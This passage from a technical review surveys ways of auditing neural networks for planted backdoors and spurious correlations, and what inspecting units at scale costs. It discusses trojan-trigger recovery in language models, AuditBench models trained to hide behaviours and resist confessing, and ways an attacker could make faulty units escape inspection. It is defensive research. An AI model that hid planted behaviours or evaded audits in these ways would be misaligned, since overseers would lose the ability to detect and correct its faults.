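An earlier competition, in 2023, had similarly discouraging results. Entrants knew the planted outputs and had to recover the inputs that produced them. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), the best methods achieved a recall of about 0.16, comparable to picking sentences at random from similar text. These methods also found many unintended triggers, which nobody had planted but which produced the same outputs. For an auditor, an unintended trigger is still evidence of a fault, but it may reveal little about what an attacker did.

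The choice of unit makes a large difference. Graham and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's activations to recognise the audit trigger, then used EPO to maximise that classifier's direction. The resulting prompts produced the planted behaviour nearly 100 per cent of the time. This method cannot discover an unknown trigger, because training the classifier requires examples of the trigger, but the result shows that EPO can find text that produces the behaviour when it has a suitable direction to maximise.

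Sparse autoencoders might find such a direction without examples, but Reese and colleagues report only one attempt, and it failed. They compared the latents active on text with and without the trigger word "playfully". The two sets overlapped less in the backdoored model than in a clean one, which would suggest that a latent had learned the trigger. But the overlap also fell between harmless texts, so they could not conclude that any latent had done so. They think training the autoencoder with more knowledge of the backdoor might help, but this again requires information the auditor is trying to find.

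### Whether planted faults are easier or harder to find

Casper and colleagues concede that planted faults may be much easier to find than real ones, because planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and output. They also chose objects that anyone would recognise, which a real attacker has no reason to do. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that many tools for reconstructing triggers work when the attacker reuses one patch but struggle when each image has a different trigger. In that case, there may be no single picture for a person to identify.

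Reese and colleagues tested whether weaker backdoors are harder to detect, using automatic detectors instead of human readers. For models that answer questions about a text, the detectors did almost as well when the trigger worked less reliably. For larger language models, four detectors had perfectly separated backdoored from clean models, but they did much worse on 12 models with weaker backdoors, in one case little better than guessing. This drop shows that perfect detection of strong backdoors doesn't guarantee detection of weaker ones, though 12 models are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

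Detection rates also depend on how a fault was planted, as well as on the auditing method. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 kinds of hidden behaviour into 56 language models and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent had more success with models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents than with those that had learned it from demonstrations. Further training against confessing made the behaviour even harder to uncover.

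In other respects, planted faults are harder to find than real ones. Many real faults follow patterns in the training data that a person could suspect in advance, such as cows appearing on grass, but nobody would guess that forks and cicadas go together. Natural exemplars can show the grass but not a planted patch, so a method could fail to find planted patches and still be useful for finding spurious correlations.

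The same oddity makes a planted trigger easier to recognise once it appears. A fork is obviously out of place in a picture of a cicada, but grass under a cow looks normal, so success with forks is weak evidence that people would notice the grass. Denain and Steinhardt's spurious cue doesn't settle whether they would, because it is a class number printed in a corner. Unlike most real cues, the number differs from class to class and means nothing to a person who doesn't know the numbering.

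The distinction between normal and abnormal, on which these tests depend, is also less clear in real networks. Reese and colleagues found that clean networks often learn shortcuts from their training data that act much like planted triggers, and that these "natural trojans" caused detectors to raise false alarms. A detection scored as a false alarm in a contest for finding planted backdoors may therefore be a real but unintended fault.

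## Audits of ordinary networks for spurious correlations

Someone who finds a suspicious unit in an ordinary network, where nobody has planted a fault, still has to show that the unit affects the network's answers. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations, which are properties of the data, from shortcuts, which are properties of the model. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, for example, but a model has a shortcut only if it bases its answers on that correlation. A unit that responds to water shows that the network can detect water, but not that it uses water to identify waterbirds.

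### DORA and the watermark detectors

Many photographs on the web have watermarks, although none of ImageNet's classes is a watermark. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, reasoned that a unit that detects something so foreign to the task should behave unlike the rest of its layer. Their method finds unusual units automatically, so that a person has to inspect only a few:

1. For each unit $i$ in a layer, synthesise $n$ images $s^i_1, \dots, s^i_n$ that activate it strongly, using the method from *Feature Visualization*.
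2. Run these images through the network and record the average activation of every unit $j$ in the layer, $\mu^i_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t f_j(s^i_t)$.
3. Put the averages into a list, $r_i = (\mu^i_1, \dots, \mu^i_k)$, where $k$ is the number of units in the layer.
4. Compute the distance between every two units from the angle between their lists, $d(i,j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - \cos(r_i, r_j)}$.
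5. Use a standard outlier-detection algorithm to flag the units that are unusually far from their nearest neighbours.
6. Look at the synthetic images of the flagged units.

In a layer with only two units, if the first unit's images activate the two units at 10 and 8, and the second unit's images activate them at 7 and 9, the distance is about 0.12. If each unit responds only to its own images, the distance is 0.71.

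Bykov and colleagues applied this to a late layer of four pretrained networks and inspected the outliers themselves.

| Network | Units in the layer | Units flagged | What the flagged units included |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 6 | One detector of Chinese characters |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 13 | Four detectors of Chinese characters |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 10 | One detector of Chinese characters |
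| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 6 | One detector of white backgrounds |

Flagging 35 units of DenseNet121 instead of 10 also revealed a detector of Latin text. In the CLIP network, the other five outliers seemed to detect rare but harmless things.

To check the labels, they added random characters to ordinary photographs and compared each unit's activation with and without the characters. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph with added characters activates the unit more than a randomly chosen one without them. Unit 154 of ResNet18 had an AUC of 0.94, the highest in the layer, and the units closest to it by DORA's distance also responded to the characters. Units can keep detecting text after a network is trained for a different task. Further training all of DenseNet121 on chest X-rays lowered the AUC of its Latin-text unit only from 0.84 to 0.81.

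One unit of the CLIP network shows why it helps that the method needs no photographs. The unit's synthetic image clearly suggests *Star Wars*, but ImageNet contains no *Star Wars* pictures, so the unit's top photographs from it are misleading. The method's weakness is that it assumes faults are unusual. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a fault that affects many units. It would probably also miss a unit that detects grass, since image classifiers ordinarily detect grass, even if the network wrongly treats grass as evidence of a cow.

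### From response to reliance

The test with added characters measures the unit's activation, not the network's answer. Limited further evidence suggests that the watermarks also affect the answer. ResNet18 classified many of the synthetic images for unit 154 and its neighbours as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom", and other researchers had already linked "carton" to Chinese watermarks. This evidence is limited because the synthetic images are extreme and may contain more than characters.

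Unit 154 is in the layer just before the output, where one can calculate part of the effect. The score for class $c$ is

$$S_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\, a_j + b_c,$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $w_{cj}$ its weight for that class. If a watermark raises the unit's activation by 2 and the weight for "carton" is 0.5, the unit adds 1 to the "carton" score. The watermark may also change other units, though, so the score as a whole could rise by more than 1 or not at all.

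Earlier layers have no single weight to look up, and later layers may discard what an earlier one detects. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show this with skin-cancer classifiers. They trained one network on ordinary photographs and another on photographs in which 40 per cent of the melanomas had an artificial microscope-lens mark. Both networks encoded the mark in their early layers when the test images contained it. The first network had filtered it out by about four layers before the output. In the second, the mark still explained a large share of the variation in the final scores.

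The choice of test images can also make a network seem to rely on a feature it does not use. Rane and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a concept is readable from a layer's activations. The more often the mark appeared with melanoma in the test images, the more important the probes made it look, even for the network trained on images without it.

Two kinds of experiment test more directly whether a network relies on a spurious feature. In the first, researchers edit the input and measure the change in the output, for instance by adding a watermark to photographs of other objects and checking whether "carton" becomes more likely. This shows whether the network relies on the watermark, but not which units are responsible. In the second, they switch the unit off and measure the change in the output. This shows whether the network needs the unit, but a polysemantic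 unit may matter because it also responds to a legitimate feature. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because the neighbours of unit 154 respond to watermarks too and could compensate for its loss.

Adding a watermark and switching off the unit together is more informative than doing either alone. Suppose the watermark normally raises the "carton" score by 3, but by only 1 when the unit is off. The unit then accounts for about two thirds of the effect.

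### Auditing every class of ImageNet

Two large audits looked for spurious features in ImageNet class by class. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) examined a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. For each of 232 classes, it selected from the last layer before the output the five units that contributed most to the class score on average. Crowd workers saw the five images that activated each unit most, with heatmaps, and judged 160 of the 1,160 class-unit pairs to be spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended this to all 1,000 classes and reports 630 spurious pairs out of 5,000. For 15 classes, all five units were spurious.

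Another check tested whether the labels applied beyond the top five images. Workers compared those five with heatmaps for other strongly activating images, from the top fifth of the class, and confirmed 96 per cent of the legitimate features but only 87 per cent of the spurious ones.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, went further and asked whether the spurious feature alone is enough to produce the answer. They also chose their units differently. For each class, they multiplied every activation in the last layer before the output by its weight for that class, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these products varied most among the class's training photographs. The class score then splits exactly into one contribution per direction,

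$$S_c(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}.$$

Maximising $\alpha_l$ finds the images for which the direction raises the class score most. In DORA, by contrast, a unit's activation may not affect the score.

For each class, they synthesised an image for each of the 128 directions with the most variation, starting from plain grey, and kept the ten directions whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. A machine-learning researcher looked at each synthetic image, the five training photographs with the highest $\alpha_l$, and heatmaps for all six images. The researcher labelled a direction spurious only if all three kinds of evidence showed mainly something other than the class object. Labelling all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. A second person checked the 337 directions labelled spurious and kept 322, spread across 233 classes.

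In the "hummingbird" class, one direction's synthetic image showed a bird feeder and no bird. Photographs alone would not have shown whether the network needed both the feeder and the bird, much as with the bird and the branch. The earlier audit had missed the feeder because the images for the five units with the largest average contribution were very similar.

To confirm such findings, Neuhaus and colleagues searched about nine million other photographs for ones that contained the spurious feature but not the class object. Four classifiers, three of which were not part of the audit, labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They chose "hummingbird" even for some feeders with bees on them, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. This is strong evidence that the classifiers rely on the spurious features, because the photographs are real and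 the test measures the classifiers' predictions. However, the researchers kept only photographs that fooled the classifiers, so the examples show that the fault exists but not how often it occurs.

They also removed the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the class scores. For 100 of the features, they then measured how well the network's confidence separated real members of the class from photographs that showed only the spurious feature. The average AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.76, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell by 0.6 percentage points. The network therefore relies on the spurious features partly through these directions. But a network that ignored the features should have an AUC close to 1, so much of the reliance apparently comes through other directions. In newer and more accurate classifiers, removing the matching directions usually improved the AUC by less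 than 0.03.

### Fewer units for each answer

Both ImageNet audits inspected a handful of units per class, although a ResNet-50 uses 2,048 for every class. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, instead changed the network so that each answer depends on fewer units. They kept everything up to the last layer and retrained only that layer, with a penalty on its weights $\beta$:

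$$\lambda\Big[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\beta\|_1\Big]$$

The second term, the sum of the weights' absolute values, pushes many weights to exactly zero. About 20 units per class were enough for a reasonably accurate ImageNet classifier.

| Last layer | All units | Ten heaviest units per class only | All except those ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
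| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

The figures are accuracies on ImageNet. In the original network, the ten units with the largest weights matter only slightly more than all the others combined. An auditor who inspected only those ten would miss much of what determines the network's answer, and one who switched them off could easily underestimate how much the network relies on what they detect.

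In a crowd study, workers saw visualisations of five units that the network used for a class, with their weights but without the class name. They chose which of three photographs the network would most confidently assign to that class. Over 1,000 tasks, they were right 63 per cent of the time for the sparse layer and 36 per cent for the original one (guessing would give 33 per cent). Both layers use the same units, so the sparse version is probably easier because five units make up a larger share of the explanation, not because each unit is clearer.

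In the audit, workers saw strongly activating photographs from two different classes, which made it easier to separate the cause of the activation from other features common to one class. They described any shared pattern and judged whether it belonged to the objects or their surroundings. Wong and colleagues then edited photographs to test some of the workers' answers. Adding a chain-link fence changed the sparse network's prediction to "ballplayer", and adding water changed it to "snorkel". The original network's prediction changed only in some cases, so a fault found in the sparse version is not necessarily as serious in the original.

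The same approach exposed a fault in a language model. Researchers had retrained a classifier of toxic comments because it treated mentions of religious and other groups as signs of toxicity. The words that most activated the retrained classifier's units suggested that it now treated such mentions as signs of harmlessness. Wong and colleagues added the word "christianity" to comments that the version with a sparse last layer had correctly labelled toxic, and it then labelled 74 per cent of them non-toxic. With the original last layer, the classifier labelled 62 per cent of the same edited comments non-toxic. This test is quick and confirms the fault without relying on an interpretation of the units.

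### Starting from the network's mistakes

An auditor can use a network's wrong answers to decide which units to inspect. For each mistake, *NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) calculates the smallest set of changes to the last layer's activations that would correct the answer, using a penalty much like the one for sparse layers. It then ranks the units by how often they are among the five most important changes.

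To visualise a unit, the method looks for an image that activates both the unit and the output for a chosen class, and that CLIP considers a good match for the name of the class. It maximises

$$(s + \epsilon)\,(a + \gamma S_c),$$

where $s$ is the match according to CLIP, $a$ the unit's activation, $S_c$ the class score, and $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ are fixed settings. The parts of the image that don't activate the unit are then masked. The class helps to separate the things a polysemantic unit responds to, since the same unit can look like dog fur in one class and a steel bridge in another. But CLIP can also add things of its own: an image for "cornet, horn, trumpet, trump" could include Donald Trump's face.

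Ju and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a standard dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training set, 95 per cent of waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of landbirds are on land. They viewed images for 30 of the 2,048 units of a ResNet-50 and chose six whose images showed water or forest. They already knew the fault, which makes it much easier to recognise. They then retrained the last layer with a penalty for giving these units special weight for either class.

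The usual measure on Waterbirds is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network does worst. The edit raised it only from 66.0 to 68.4 per cent, or to 72.4 per cent when Ju and colleagues also selected the version of the network with the best accuracy on its weaker class. A rival method that used an extra set of labelled concepts reached 83.6 per cent. The six labels may well be right, but either these units account for only a small part of the network's reliance on backgrounds or the edit did not weaken them much.

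The method also revealed a spurious correlation that nobody had deliberately added to the data. In a network trained on photographs of flowers, one unit responded to a watermark found in pictures of sweet peas. Reducing the influence of this unit and two others raised accuracy on the network's weakest class from 33 to 58 per cent and lowered overall accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Because the three units were changed together, the result doesn't show how much the watermark unit contributed to the improvement.

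### Associations that the top images hide

So far the auditors have looked mainly at the inputs that activate a unit most. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) found that images from the middle of a unit's activation range can be more revealing. They trained a small network to recognise white shapes on a black background, using data in which squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right.

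The six images with the highest "square" output were all large squares, and nothing about them suggested that position mattered. Of six images with an output near zero, three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. Position had apparently raised the output for the three other shapes and lowered it for the two squares elsewhere.

A simple calculation shows why it is useful to inspect images in the middle of the output range. Suppose the output starts at $-3.5$, a square adds 4 and a position on the left adds 3. A square on the left then scores 3.5, a square elsewhere 0.5, another shape on the left $-0.5$, and another shape elsewhere $-3.5$. The images near zero are those with exactly one of the two cues. The top images have both, so a viewer could not tell from them whether position had any effect, even if they were all on the left.

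O'Mahony and colleagues applied the same idea to a network that recognised blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1 per cent of the training images showed blond men. They took the images with middling outputs, removed those with doubtful labels, sorted the rest into groups and looked at a few from each. One group consisted of blond people with masculine features, which suggested that the network associated blond hair with women. Retraining the last layer on a balanced selection of the middling images raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8 to 85.5 per cent, though average accuracy fell from 95.4 to 90.9 per cent. On Waterbirds, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 68.4 to 87.8 per cent.

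These gains show that the middle of the activation range contains useful counterexamples. They are weaker evidence that a person could discover an unknown fault there, because both datasets are well-known tests with known faults. The study also examined only output units. A middling activation of a unit inside the network may reflect a faint version of what it detects, in which case the viewer has no conflicting cues to notice.

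### Medical images

Medical classifiers suit such audits because equipment and markings often accompany a diagnosis. In photographs of skin, for example, plasters appear mostly beside harmless lesions, so a classifier may learn to treat a plaster as a sign that a lesion is harmless. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) review ways to find such faults in data from skin photographs, the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. They contrast activation maximisation with relevance maximisation, which uses a heatmap method to estimate how much a unit contributed to a particular answer and selects the images where it contributed most.

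The two selections can differ because the images that activate a plaster unit most will show plasters whether or not the classifier uses them, whereas the images with the highest relevance should be ones where the plaster affected the diagnosis. Relevance also depends on the class, so it can distinguish legitimate use of a feature for one diagnosis from misuse of the same feature for another. However, relevance is an estimate, and editing the image tests a feature's effect more directly.

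Even experts may find synthetic images hard to use in pathology. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, four pathologists assigned images to nine types of tissue. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.75 for real scans and 0.31 for images synthesised to maximise a class score. Specialists who disagree about which tissue such an image shows are unlikely to agree on whether it shows a fault in the network.

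In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) audited chest X-ray classifiers for collapsed lung, using natural images and a language model to interpret them. Doctors often treat collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. The researchers made the correlation between drains and collapsed lung perfect in their training set of 1,152 images. The resulting classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3 per cent, compared with 56.0 per cent for one trained on balanced data.

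They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 latents on the network that supplied the classifier's features, and kept the 120 latents that best separated X-rays with the condition from those without it. Claude Opus 5.5 described what each latent highlighted and scored how likely it was to be a spurious cue. It gave 38 latents a score of at least 8 out of 10. Besides drains, the cues these latents highlighted included heart monitor leads, text printed on the image and the black border around the image.

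To test whether these cues mattered, Fel, Kowal and colleagues used the latents to find directions in the network's activations, then retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on them. In several versions, worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded that of the classifier trained on balanced data. This is much better evidence of reliance than the descriptions alone, but each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The researchers also used drain labels to balance the images from which they derived the directions and to choose the settings, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault could not do. Because the penalty covered several cues at once, the improvement does not show that the classifier had relied on any particular one, such as the printed text.

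## What it costs to have people inspect every unit

In the audits of ordinary networks described so far, people looked only at a few units per class or at units that a program had picked out. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that giving their forced-choice test to each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000, or some $3.60 a unit.

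At 30 answers a unit, the test needs 210,000 usable answers. They paid $2.79 for a session with 40 scored questions, so that many answers would cost about $14,600. But they rejected 43 per cent of the answers they collected, mostly for signs of carelessness. Paying for the rejected answers too would bring the total to about $25,700, which probably explains the higher estimate. At their target wage of $15 an hour, a session lasts about 11 minutes, so the 30 answers for one unit take roughly eight minutes.

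### From 7,000 units to 34 million

Newer sets of units are much larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 33,554,432 latents. The table shows what inspecting several sets would cost at the GoogLeNet price, and how long it would take one person at one minute per unit, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

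| Set of units | Number of units | Cost of the forced-choice test | Time at one minute a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 7,000 | $25,000 | 117 hours |
| Autoencoder at the low end of the typical range | 16,384 | $59,000 | 273 hours |
| Autoencoder at the high end of the typical range | 262,144 | $940,000 | 2.2 working years |
| Largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | $120 million | 280 working years |

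Only the GoogLeNet cost is a published estimate, and the other costs are illustrations. The price comes from a test with photographs, but Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on text. Anyone buying work on this scale would also probably negotiate a different rate.

One minute a unit is also optimistic. At eight minutes a unit, the time the forced-choice test takes, inspecting the largest autoencoder would take more than 2,300 working years. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes one of the larger manual efforts, in which researchers labelled about 6,600 latents from three vision transformers. Latents in the middle layers often took a lot of thought, because they responded to things like the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. The researchers also spent time repeatedly checking one another's labels.

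An auditor could shorten the work by skipping dead latents, which were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest autoencoder were dead. The remaining 11.7 million would cost about $42 million to test, or take 98 working years at a minute each. However, a latent for a secret password could also look dead, because ordinary text doesn't contain the password. The total could also be higher, since this autoencoder covers only one layer of the model, and Templeton and colleagues say their features are incomplete even for that layer.

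### Cheaper and more expensive questions

The forced-choice test measures how well people can predict a unit's response, but it doesn't produce a label. Labels can be much cheaper. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), crowd workers described about 20,000 units from seven vision models. For each unit, a worker saw the 15 images that activated it most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and wrote one sentence about what they had in common. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid eight cents. Three people described each unit, so each unit cost 24 cents, about a fifteenth of the price of the forced-choice test.

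Checking whether a label describes all of a unit's responses can cost far more than writing the label. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation between a unit's activation on an image and whether the image contains what the label describes. Having three people check one label against all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600.

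They reduced this to 72 cents by showing two workers only 90 images. A random sample of 90 might not contain a single lizard, so they used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess which images fit the label. They then chose each image $x$ with a probability roughly proportional to

$$|\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)|,$$

where $\bar a(x)$ is how far the unit's activation is from its average and $\bar c(x)$ is how far SigLIP's guess is from its average. To correct for this selection, an image that is ten times as likely to appear as in a random sample counts only a tenth as much in the result. They also combined the workers' answers with SigLIP's guess. In a trial with real workers, the estimated correlation was typically off by about 12 per cent. Random selection and simpler ways of combining answers would have cost about 150 times as much for the same accuracy.

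Even at 72 cents per label, checking one label for every latent in the largest autoencoder would cost $24 million, and someone would have to write the labels first. The saving also depends on a machine recognising what the label describes, which it may not be able to do if the pattern has no everyday name.

According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), labelling cost is one of the main reasons crowd studies check labels only against the inputs that activate a unit most. The cost of thorough checks therefore limits the quality of the evidence as well as the number of units inspected.

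### Finding inputs and reading them

Inspecting a unit takes computation to find the inputs that explain it and time for people to read them. A single corpus search can cover thousands of units, as Thompson and colleagues point out, but each unit needs its own optimisation run.

Cardoso and colleagues report that one optimisation run for a fairly small language model takes about 80 seconds on a single graphics processor. At that rate, one run for each of 16,384 latents would take 15 days. Running 34 million latents would take 85 years, or about a month on 1,000 processors. Images can take longer. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel needed two to 90 minutes for each batch of synthetic images, and several batches per unit to find suitable settings.

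The time people spend reading inputs also grows with the number of units, however the inputs were found. Even if finding them took no time, reading 34 million sets at a minute each would still take 280 working years, and only replacing the human reader would reduce that figure.

### The odds of a random audit

People usually inspect only a small sample of units. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five raters judged 150 latents from one language model and seven raters judged 192 from another. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 autoencoders, or 405 in all. A few hundred latents can be enough to compare types of autoencoder, as these studies did, but may not be enough to find a fault.

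Suppose a network has $N$ units, of which $K$ are faulty, and an auditor inspects $n$ units at random. The probability of seeing at least one faulty unit is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

If only one unit is faulty, the chance that a sample of $n$ out of $N$ units includes it is $n/N$. A sample of 300 from 7,000 units would include it about 4 per cent of the time. If ten units were faulty, the same sample would include at least one of them about 35 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would have to inspect about 1,810 units if ten were faulty and 6,650 if only one was. In the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, a sample of 300 would include a single faulty latent about once in 112,000 audits.

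These odds assume that the auditor recognises a faulty unit on sight. If the auditor recognises it only half the time, they will find the single faulty unit about 2 per cent of the time by sampling 300 units, and half the time by inspecting all 7,000. Even a recognition rate of half may be too optimistic, since people in Casper and colleagues' study did no better than that on average with any single tool, even though they had a list of possible triggers.

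False alarms also add work. An auditor who wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the harmless units in GoogLeNet would have to run a further test on each of about 350 units.

### What more labour does not cure

Inspecting units one by one assumes that a fault is visible in a single unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledge that their approach assumes individual units encode features, and that networks may instead encode a feature jointly in many units. For example, a trigger might slightly raise the activation of 20 units, each of which adds 0.3 to the score for the wrong class. The combined increase of 6 could decide the answer, even if each unit's strongest exemplars show something harmless.

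Inspecting combinations of units is impractical. GoogLeNet's 7,000 units form about 24.5 million pairs, which would take 204 working years to inspect at a minute each, and a fault could involve more than two units. Sparse autoencoders can also split one feature among several latents. In a related failure called absorption, a latent for a general feature stays inactive in some cases because a more specific latent represents them instead. Someone inspecting the general latent would then have no reason to suspect that it has exceptions. *C²R* (2026) proposes a training method to reduce both splitting and absorption.

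People also describe the same neuron differently. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, one person said a neuron responded to "chains, poles and animals", another said "long, thin objects" and a third said "brown snakes". These descriptions are compatible, but they would lead an auditor to expect different behaviour from the neuron.

Having more people describe a neuron doesn't necessarily produce a better label. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) compared automatic labels with human descriptions of 103 neurons, chosen because at least two of the three descriptions of each were similar. Labelling every neuron "depictions" matched the human descriptions better on average than any of the three automatic methods did. A vague word is never far in meaning from anyone's description, so choosing labels for agreement can lose the detail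 that would reveal a fault.

Expertise helps more with some judgements than with others. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two experienced researchers judged interpretations of 40 latents. Their plausibility ratings agreed closely (rank correlation 0.87), but they chose the same category for the type of relation in only 70 per cent of cases. Deciding whether a unit is faulty also means choosing between categories, and is perhaps harder.

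*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), in which two of the researchers rated latents themselves, warns that raters may be overconfident about a latent that responds to several things, and may miss an abstract pattern that is hard to see in a list of examples. People's confidence is a poor guide to which units they have misunderstood, at least with synthetic images, so an auditor can't rely on sending only the doubtful cases to a second reader.

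The work also has to start again for each new model because, as Cardoso and colleagues note, latents are specific to the model they come from. A company that retrained a GoogLeNet-sized network every month and tested every unit each time would spend $300,000 a year. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) calls interpretability a laborious process that depends on human specialists, and suggests that transferring knowledge between models could speed it up considerably.

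Some labels probably carry over when a new version of a model is only a slightly modified copy of the old one. An auditor could compare each unit's activations on the same images before and after the change, and inspect again only the units that differ. But if someone planted a backdoor during the change, the unit that responds to its trigger might behave as before on every image without the trigger, so the auditor might not inspect it again.

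### Choosing which units to read

Comparing models does not require people to inspect every unit. The 84 units that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel drew from each model were roughly enough for this, and at $3.60 each they would cost about $300. The required sample hardly depends on the size of the model, so the same number would do for a model with millions of units. But if GoogLeNet had a single faulty unit, a random sample of 84 would include it only 1.2 per cent of the time, and even then it would hardly change the average.

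Ranking units by importance is more useful for finding faults that affect many ordinary inputs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* estimates how much each latent contributes to the score for a class, and keeps only the latents with the largest contributions in each layer. Simplified to one unit, the estimate is

$$I = (a - a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the unit's activation on the image, $a'$ is its median activation over the dataset and $m$ is the class score relative to the other classes. If a classifier often uses grass to recognise cows, the units that detect grass should rank high on photographs of cows. The researchers used their method to find and reduce spurious correlations of this kind.

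The ranking can miss a backdoor. If a unit responds only to a trigger, $a$ and $a'$ are both zero on clean photographs, so the same formula gives it an estimated importance of zero. Casper and colleagues' way of selecting inner units had the same weakness. The ranking can help explain a known failure, because $a$ is large once the auditor has an image that sets it off, but it is a poor way to discover a failure that never occurs in the available images. The researchers also treat frequent activation as a sign of importance, which would put a unit for a rare trigger near the bottom.

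Inspecting only outliers is a better way to search for a rare fault, because a unit can behave unusually without affecting ordinary answers. DORA flagged 35 of the 4,864 units in the layers it examined. At $3.60 a unit, testing those 35 would cost about $125, while testing all of them would cost roughly $17,500.

How much this helps depends on how often faulty units are outliers. Suppose a faulty unit in GoogLeNet had an even chance of being among the 70 most unusual units. A random sample of 70 units would have only a 1 per cent chance of including it. But nobody knows the real chance for undiscovered faults, and an attacker who knew the method could try to make the faulty unit look ordinary.

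An auditor could check what the outlier method had missed by also reading a random sample of the units it did not flag. If all 300 units in a sample from the remaining 6,930 looked harmless, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 70 of the 6,930 were faulty, provided that faulty units were recognisable. This would rule out a widespread problem, but it would be almost no evidence against there being a single faulty unit.

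## Replacing the human reader with a model

People cannot read the exemplars of millions of latents, so researchers increasingly use programs to do the reading. A program can name what a unit's inputs have in common, score how well the name fits, and pick out the units a person should examine. A program that does one of these jobs well may not do the others well. For example, a plausible name can be wrong, and correctly naming a harmless unit doesn't help an auditor find a backdoor.

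### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming without a language model. They assembled a collection of images in which people had marked where each of 1,197 concepts appears, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each channel $k$, they found the activation that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions, and marked the regions above that level, $M_k(x)$, in every image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region that people had labelled as concept $c$, the match between channel and concept is the area the two regions share, divided by the area they cover together:

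$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The channel gets the name of the best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This is a low bar, because two regions of equal size need to share only about 8 per cent of their area to pass. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off for this reason, and adds that a match doesn't show what the channel contributes to the network's output. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many detectors they find but not how networks rank.

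People also rated whether the names fitted. In the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names and 91 per cent of the names people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 per cent, because the list used for automatic naming had too few words for simple patterns. If a channel detects something that isn't on the list, such as an attacker's trigger, the method cannot name it correctly.

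### Describing a neuron and scoring the description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, replaced the fixed list with free text. GPT-4 did the reading, in three steps:

1. It sees passages with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. Given only the description, it predicts the activation at each token of a set of passages.
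3. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_t$ and the actual ones $a_t$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

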